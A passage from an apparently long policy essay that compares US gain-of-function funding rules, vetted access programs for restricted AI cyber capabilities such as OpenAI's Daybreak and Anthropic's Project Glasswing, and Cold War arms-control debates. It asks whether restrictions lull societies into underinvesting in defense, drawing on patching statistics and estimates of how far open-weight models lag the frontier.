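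Secrecy made the problem worse. The United States had not included the projects in its annual declarations, and in July 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Convention. If American intelligence had found the same bomb in a rival's laboratory, officials would probably have suspected a weapons program. The projects may have complied with the Convention, but they made it easier for other governments to describe offensive work as threat assessment.

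### US funding rules for risky pathogen research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it raises little concern. The dispute is about whether the knowledge gained is worth the danger in the small share of studies that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause more serious disease.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause also did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous.

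The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the agency later let 10 of them continue. A share that large could mean that officials were too generous, or that the pause was too broad, since scientists studying MERS had complained that it blocked work on vaccines and drugs. An outsider would need the reasons for each exception to judge between these explanations.

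The government ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework under which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The framework excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and activities associated with developing and producing vaccines. A pathogen did not count as enhanced even if vaccine work had made it more transmissible or more virulent.

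During the pause, an official had to find that a project was urgent to exempt it, whereas the 2017 exclusions applied automatically to whole categories of activity. The automatic exclusions spare routine vaccine production a long review. But an inspector can more easily confirm that a project is "associated with" vaccines than that it needs a dangerous change to a virus. In 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended removing the blanket exclusions.

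Limited transparency makes it hard to judge how much the exclusions mattered. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that HHS told only other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it had and how it managed their risks. In 2023 GAO had asked HHS to adopt standard terms for identifying proposals that needed review, and to explain publicly who reviewed them and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

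#### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

A 2024 policy combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for other dual-use biological research. Its starting date was May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the policy and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that earlier policies had lacked enforcement, transparency and top-down oversight. The replacement came late, and Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without one.

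The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Work that might meet this definition can receive funding once a single independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it does not.

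Unlike the 2017 framework, the policy does not automatically exempt vaccine work. It does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, but according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh their potential benefit against the potential harm. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the HHS office for emergency preparedness, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". The seven outcomes are fairly clear, but reviewers will still need judgment to weigh a vaccine's uncertain benefit against the uncertain risk of an outbreak.

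The ban also gives scientists a reason to dispute how their projects are classified. Once reviewers decide that a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, a risk mitigation plan can't allow it to proceed, because the plan must ensure that no such research takes place. A scientist who expects a defensive benefit therefore has to raise it earlier, when reviewers decide whether the danger is substantial. The defensive purpose can still affect whether a project meets the definition, but it doesn't exempt a project that does.

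Several checks limit this. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition, and an official at their institution must certify the application. Scientists who make false statements can lose federal funding for up to five years. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that a proposal falls outside the definition. If it audited that many at random, a scientist who made one false statement would have a 25 percent chance of having it audited, and one who made four would have a 68 percent chance of having at least one audited. The actual share audited may be much smaller, since the requirement applies across federally funded life sciences.

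An agency can also ask for a faster review if a project's benefits exceed its risks and it either responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security". The review then takes at most 30 days instead of about 90. Speeding up the review of urgent defensive work is safer than skipping it, although reviewers who have only a month and face pressure from a security agency may miss more.

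The policy's largest gaps are in its coverage. Institutions without federal life-science funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal oversight of privately funded research is mostly limited to the rules on handling listed agents. The 2026 policy also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist could use AI to design a dangerous agent without violating the ban, which would apply once the scientist proposed to make the agent with federal money.

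#### Whether the research protects anyone

How broad an exemption should be depends on how much the exempt work contributes to defense, and experts disagree about that. At the signing of the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that such research "does not protect us from pandemics". *Infection Control Today*'s "Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?" (2026) reported fears among infectious disease specialists that restrictions on carefully regulated research would leave the country less prepared.

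GAO's review of the literature supports neither side completely. It found that scientists had learned from the research how pathogens infect people and cause disease. Experts broadly agreed that the research could be dangerous, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. These findings weaken the case for a blanket exemption, but basic knowledge can take decades to produce a vaccine, so the lack of a direct link does not show that the work was useless.

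NIH said in a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Some of those projects may turn out to be both safe and useful for defense, and the suspension will have delayed them by more than a year.

### Vetted access to restricted AI capabilities

AI developers make similar exemptions when they let selected defenders use capabilities they withhold from the public. OpenAI runs the most detailed program, Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers work such as analyzing malware, sorting reported flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and writing exploits to confirm a flaw is real. OpenAI's models refuse fewer security requests from approved users, and Red gives access to models specialized in cybersecurity.

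Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid account, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red is open only to approved businesses and other organizations, with a few exceptions. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely.

Daybreak therefore combines all four kinds of test. The identity check concerns the user, the approved tasks concern the activity, and the limits on particular models are technical. The purpose test is a ban on "dual-use" work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. Users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Like the 2022 export rule, Daybreak uses the owner's consent to distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder.

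OpenAI can check a user's identity fairly well, but it has more trouble checking permission, since a real security company could still aim the model at a network whose owner never agreed. Because users keep working through its service, OpenAI can do more than an export inspector to look for suspicious requests and cut off access, whereas an exporter can rarely take back software it has shipped. Monitoring is harder when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to keep its data. Daybreak does not include that arrangement by default, and customers who combine it with GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialized models, must set up a separate form of safety processing.

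The exemption is narrower for the newest models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer from Astra, OpenAI's more powerful model. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users too. That could be sound if defenders have used the extra time to fix flaws, or if experience with Red users has shown that abuse is rare. If OpenAI widened access just because customers asked, the restriction would be eroding.

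OpenAI's program has also grown quickly. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported a plan to expand trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In September, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) described a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support, which OpenAI wanted defenders to use within six months. Defenders with few resources would get priority. These defenders, such as the schools and small agencies discussed earlier, may benefit most because they can't afford much security, but they may also be the least able to protect an account from theft. The six-month target gives OpenAI a reason to approve them quickly.

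Ordinary Daybreak users may not resell access or build it into products for customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved partners such as Cloudflare and Cisco can put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, and that OpenAI helps partners build safeguards and controls. The risk then depends largely on how carefully each partner checks its customers and how much of the capability the product exposes. A scanner that only reports flaws in a customer's own code is much less risky than a general tool for writing exploits.

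Anthropic has restricted access more tightly through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. Each company decides who qualifies for its own products. The 2026 pathogen policy requires an independent reviewer, but Daybreak's terms do not mention one.

Biological capabilities are harder to exempt safely. An exemption for intrusion software can depend on the permission of the network's owner, but nobody can consent to an outbreak on behalf of the people it would infect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a program to give vetted life-science customers, including some in biodefense, a less restricted version. A developer offering such access has to rely on the customer's identity, stated purpose and laboratory safety record, and can't see what happens in the laboratory after the model has answered.

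### Telling erosion from sound tailoring

An exemption that grows is not necessarily eroding the rule. These measures would help researchers tell the difference:

| Measure | Suggests erosion | Suggests sound tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that is exempt | It rises while defensive results stay flat | It rises along with patches, vaccines or other results |
| Quality of review | Outside experts would have refused many approved cases | Outside experts usually reach the same decision |
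| Diversion to harmful use | Investigators trace attacks or leaks to exempt users | Investigators look hard and find few cases |
| Changes to the terms | Officials add categories without evidence | Officials close loopholes and drop categories that don't help |

By these measures, the intrusion-software exclusions look fairly well tailored. The 2017 text ties them to people who can fix a problem, and the American regulator closed a loophole within months of its first rule taking effect. The vaccine and surveillance exclusions of 2017 look weaker because they covered broad categories and the department published little about its reviews. Officials later removed these exclusions, which shows that an exemption can be taken back, although doing so took more than eight years.

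Diversion matters more as an exemption spreads to users who contribute less to defense. Suppose each honest user prevents 0.1 units of harm and each dishonest one causes 5. The exemption then reduces harm as long as fewer than about 2 percent of users are dishonest. If officials later admit a group whose honest members prevent only 0.02 units each, the dishonest share of that group must stay below about 0.4 percent. Later applicants therefore need stricter vetting, but a program trying to grow has a reason to vet them less.

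Risk compensation can also widen an exemption. For example, OpenAI might extend Red access to individuals because a well-publicized year of patching had made attacks seem less dangerous.

OpenAI could make Daybreak easier to judge by publishing how many applicants it refuses, how many accounts it closes for abuse and how many flaws approved users help fix. It could also ask outside experts to judge a random sample of applications without seeing its decisions, then compare their decisions with its own.

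## Whether restrictions lead societies to underinvest in defense

People who believe that attackers can't get a dangerous capability may see little reason to pay for protection against it. Some of that saving is sensible, so underinvestment means spending less on defense than the restriction's true effect justifies. In the constructed example, suppose that defenses which stop a share d of the harm cost 100d². If the restriction stops a share r of the harm, the best d is (1 − r)/2. That is 0.1 for a restriction that stops 80 percent of the harm, and 0.45 for one that stops 10 percent. If the true figure is 10 percent, a society that wrongly believes it is 80 percent will choose a d of 0.1 and suffer 81 units of harm, compared with 49.5 if it had judged correctly.

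### Whether arms control lulled democracies

Critics of arms control argued throughout the Cold War that treaties would lull democracies into neglecting their defenses while the Soviet Union kept arming. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center and a supporter of arms control, traces this argument through several treaties in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West", which they expected to reduce vigilance and make the United States and its allies less willing to keep up their defenses.

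The chiefs recommended a set of safeguards, and the Senate demanded them. The government promised to keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and get better at detecting Soviet ones. It went on to conduct more than 700 underground tests.

Krepon counts the warnings about euphoria as false alarms. The tests do show that the weapons program survived the treaty, but the safeguards may be the reason. If so, the chiefs could have been right about the danger and also have found the remedy. However, the safeguards preserved much of the testing that supporters of a test ban wanted to stop. That testing is an imperfect parallel for hardening, since most of it served to develop weapons. The promise to improve detection is closer to what a legislature might attach to an AI restriction.

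Arms control can also increase military effort, which the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called a "stimulating" effect. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, Bunn (1990) concedes to critics that governments often justify new weapons as bargaining chips in negotiations. A government has to build a missile, or appear ready to build it, before it can trade it away.

Henry Kissinger answered the lulling argument when he defended the SALT I accords, the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. He told members of Congress that the question was "whether we can trust ourselves". If national survival required a weapons program, he argued, the country should pay for it without needing constant tension as a motive. This is a good argument about what a democracy should do, but it doesn't address Taylor's worry about what voters and legislators will do once the tension has gone.

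The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a better example for the critics. The writer Norman Podhoretz cited them in arguing against President Reagan's arms talks, saying that democracies had cut back while totalitarian states had built up. For years the United States did build fewer warships than the treaties allowed. The limits themselves can't explain that shortfall, but a sense of security from the treaties could, as could the tight budgets of the Depression.

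Defense cuts after a treaty can be rational offsetting rather than a sign of lulling. In 1990 Bunn expected a treaty on conventional forces in Europe to remove up to ten Warsaw Pact weapons for every NATO weapon in many categories. The Soviet Union would then need months to prepare an attack, and NATO could rely more on reserves. This greater reliance on reserves would be rational because inspectors would confirm that the tanks had gone. Bunn also wanted inspectors permanently stationed at selected fuel and ammunition depots, so that NATO would notice if the threat returned.

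The case for relaxing is much weaker if the other side cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the Soviet Union and later Russia circumvented or violated their agreements, and that the benefit to American security is questionable at best. If so, anyone who relaxed because of those treaties relaxed too much, though Soviet cheating is not evidence that Americans did relax.

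The fear that restrictions will lull a society into neglecting its defenses can also weaken them. By 2014, according to Krepon, opponents of arms control were blocking the modernization of monitoring systems and opposing full funding for treaty implementation. Countries use monitoring to detect when a restriction has failed, so weakening it leaves everyone more exposed, whether or not the treaty reassured them.

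### Biodefense after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to defend against the argument that restrictions lull societies into underinvesting in defense. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the program until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

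Western defenses against chemical and biological weapons shrank in the 1970s. In January 1973 the US Army announced that it would abolish its Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for these defenses. Britain handed its main microbiological defense laboratory to civilian health authorities in 1979.

The timing makes it hard to blame the treaty for all of this. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the signing. Ending the offensive program closed laboratories and dispersed experts who would also have been useful for defense, and this would have happened even without a convention. The Army's announcement came nine months after the signing, which fits the lulling argument better. But the Chemical Corps dealt mainly with chemical weapons, which the convention did not ban, and the whole Army was shrinking as the Vietnam War ended.

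In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Israel captured Soviet-made vehicles and equipment designed for fighting in contaminated areas. American officers concluded that Soviet forces were prepared for chemical warfare, and the Army dropped its plan in 1976, a year after the convention took effect and with its terms unchanged. American spending on biological defense then rose in the 1980s. Defensive effort seems to have depended more on evidence of a threat than on the treaty.

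The convention may still have done harm by making officials less likely to look for such evidence. It had no inspectors, so each country had to rely on its own intelligence agencies to find violations, and an official who assumed that the Soviet Union was complying had little reason to fund an expensive search. The convention would then have lulled officials into spending too little on intelligence, rather than on vaccines. A historian could test this by comparing how much American agencies spent on finding Soviet biological weapons before and after 1972.

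### Neglect with or without restrictions

The main rival explanation is that governments neglect prevention with or without restrictions. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be reelected therefore have a reason to spend on relief rather than preparedness.

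Later work suggests that voters are not simply shortsighted. In a 2011 study of elections from 1970 to 2006, John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that when a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, voters punished the president and rewarded the governor. Voters could evidently tell which official was responsible. But disaster aid is easy to see, whereas people mostly notice preparedness when it fails, so this finding is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's result on preparedness.

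Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, described earlier, is that hardening requires many agencies to cooperate. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say the federal government has taken little concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. If measures can stall even when both sides support them, a lack of hardening doesn't have to be the result of complacency.

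The two explanations predict different patterns. If restrictions cause the neglect, defensive effort should fall, or grow more slowly, after a restriction begins and recover when it ends. If voters and institutions cause it, effort should be low before, during and after the restriction, and rise mainly after disasters. Biodefense in the 1970s and 1980s looks more like the second pattern, though the warnings came from a foreign war rather than an attack at home.

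### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing offers a more direct test, because it combined a restriction on an AI model with a defensive program. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software access to the model. It promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

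In its May update, Anthropic reported that most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. Hardening can be fast when the same organization finds the flaw, writes the patch and sends it to users, as Mozilla does with Firefox.

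Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The disclosure process normally allows 90 days, which partly explains the gap. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

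Many of the reported flaws were also less serious than Claude had estimated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude considered 91.5 percent of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In November, Poireault reported that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 45 reports. He had analyzed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as minor. A low patch count exaggerates the remaining danger because some reports don't need a patch. Maintainers also spent time on reports that didn't improve security.

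### Defenders who were left out

The first partners in Anthropic's Mythos rollout came mostly from technology and finance. Companies that supply operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, pressed for access at roundtables and other meetings, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other infrastructure, did not have Mythos either, although some other agencies were using it.

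On June 2, eight weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in the first group. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

Small operators may have gained little from either round. A former CISA employee argued in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that the project left small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals "entirely unserved". That is probably too strong, because a utility benefits when its software vendor finds and fixes a flaw. But somebody at the utility still has to install the patch, and these operators often have no security team.

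The complaints suggest that restrictions can weaken defense even without making anyone complacent. A supplier of pump controls that lobbies for access wants to look for flaws but can't use the best tool, because the restriction blocks many defenders as well as attackers. Vetted access reduces this problem only as fast as the developer can vet people. In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) opened a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals.

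Secrecy can have a similar effect. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that Anthropic had recently allowed partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, to speed up repairs. Before that, people who could have fixed a flaw might not have heard about it.

### How much time the restriction bought

How much work defenders could finish before attackers got similar tools depended on how far other models lagged behind the frontier. If a model's weights are published, anyone can run it without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that such models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

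The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a non-frontier model released seven months before it, so it probably lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

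AISI calls this lag "preparation time", which is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. If it applied to Mythos Preview, comparable open models would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warned that the lag did not predict when open models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview. A later test supports that caution. The Decoder reported that the UK and US institutes found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

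Other closed models could also shorten the time. AISI saw a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Patching open-source software looks slow next to any of these estimates. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Garrity examined it around the beginning of September, and Anthropic reported 629 on November 2, an increase of roughly 100 a month. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 1,862 of the flaws reported to maintainers. Even if every patch so far fixed one of those, and none of the 3,225 unchecked reports needed any work, patching the rest would take another year at that pace.

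The pace is uncertain. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings showed only 15 new fixes over about the same two months in which the dashboard showed 208. Maintainers also patch some flaws without announcing it, and the calculation leaves out partners' repairs to their own products.

A patch also protects nobody until someone installs it, and publishing one can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) described Google's November findings that at least one operation could turn a newly released patch into a working attack without a human. A hospital that used to have weeks to install an update may now have much less time. If the restriction leads to thousands of patches, some small operators that don't install them could end up more exposed than before.

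The restriction may still have held long enough to matter. Garrity said in an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers used was not growing from year to year. This could mean that limited access kept the best tools from attackers, that the threat was smaller than advertised, or that attackers had not caught up yet.

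### Whether limited access prompted defense or excused delay

Several organizations clearly did more defensive work after April. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), and Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. By November the makers of the Ubuntu operating system were letting paying customers install AI-written patches before engineers had finished reviewing them.

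This is evidence against a general fall in defensive effort, but weaker evidence that the restriction caused effort to rise. Anthropic announced that it had a very capable model at the same time as it announced that it would limit access. News of the model's capabilities would have alarmed software companies even if everyone could use it, and perhaps alarmed them more. An open release might have led to faster patching, but also to many more attacks.

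Some of the new work didn't depend on the restricted model. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Who is responsible for a repair, and whether they have staff to make it, may matter more than which model found the flaw.

None of this shows that an owner postponed an upgrade because attackers lacked Mythos Preview. Such delays would be hard to see, however, since water companies don't announce upgrades they have put off. The suppliers who pressed for access were paying attention, so complacency is more likely among operators who never asked for it.

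Delaying defensive investment is especially risky when a restriction is temporary. Suppose a utility needs a year to replace an old control system, and attackers will get a capable model in six months. The utility will be exposed for six months if it starts now, and for twelve if it waits until attackers have the model. A utility that expects the restriction to last will wait, so a developer that tells customers how soon rivals will catch up gives them a reason to start.

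Researchers could use the staggered rollout of Glasswing to look for complacency. Some organizations got access in April, others in June and most not at all. If organizations without access installed patches more slowly after April than before, and said that attackers could not yet use such models, that would be evidence that the restrictions had made them complacent. If they installed patches faster, the models alarmed them more than the restrictions reassured them. The groups differ in size and skill, so researchers would have to compare each organization with its own earlier record.

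### Public spending in 2025 and 2026

Public budgets provide little evidence that restrictions caused neglect of defense. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting $491 million from CISA's budget of about $3 billion, and the agency lost roughly a third of its staff that year. The proposed cut was nearly five times the value of the credits Anthropic later promised for Glasswing. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The department said it would move the money to other vaccine technologies, so total biodefense spending may have fallen by less.

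These decisions came at least seven months before Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, so that restriction can't have caused them. Officials also had no strict federal AI rules to rely on. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The administration justified the cuts by accusing CISA of censorship and questioning how well the vaccines worked. Federal restrictions and parts of federal defense were shrinking at the same time, whereas the lulling argument predicts that defense shrinks when restrictions grow.

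In 2026 the growth in reported software flaws overwhelmed at least one public program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds technical details to a national database of these flaws, which security teams use to decide what to patch first. It did this for more than 42,000 flaws in 2025. Help Net Security reported that NIST could no longer keep up and would prioritize flaws that attackers were known to use and those in federal or critical software. This is a sensible way to use a fixed staff, but a small hospital that relies on the database for other flaws now gets less help while AI is finding more flaws than ever.
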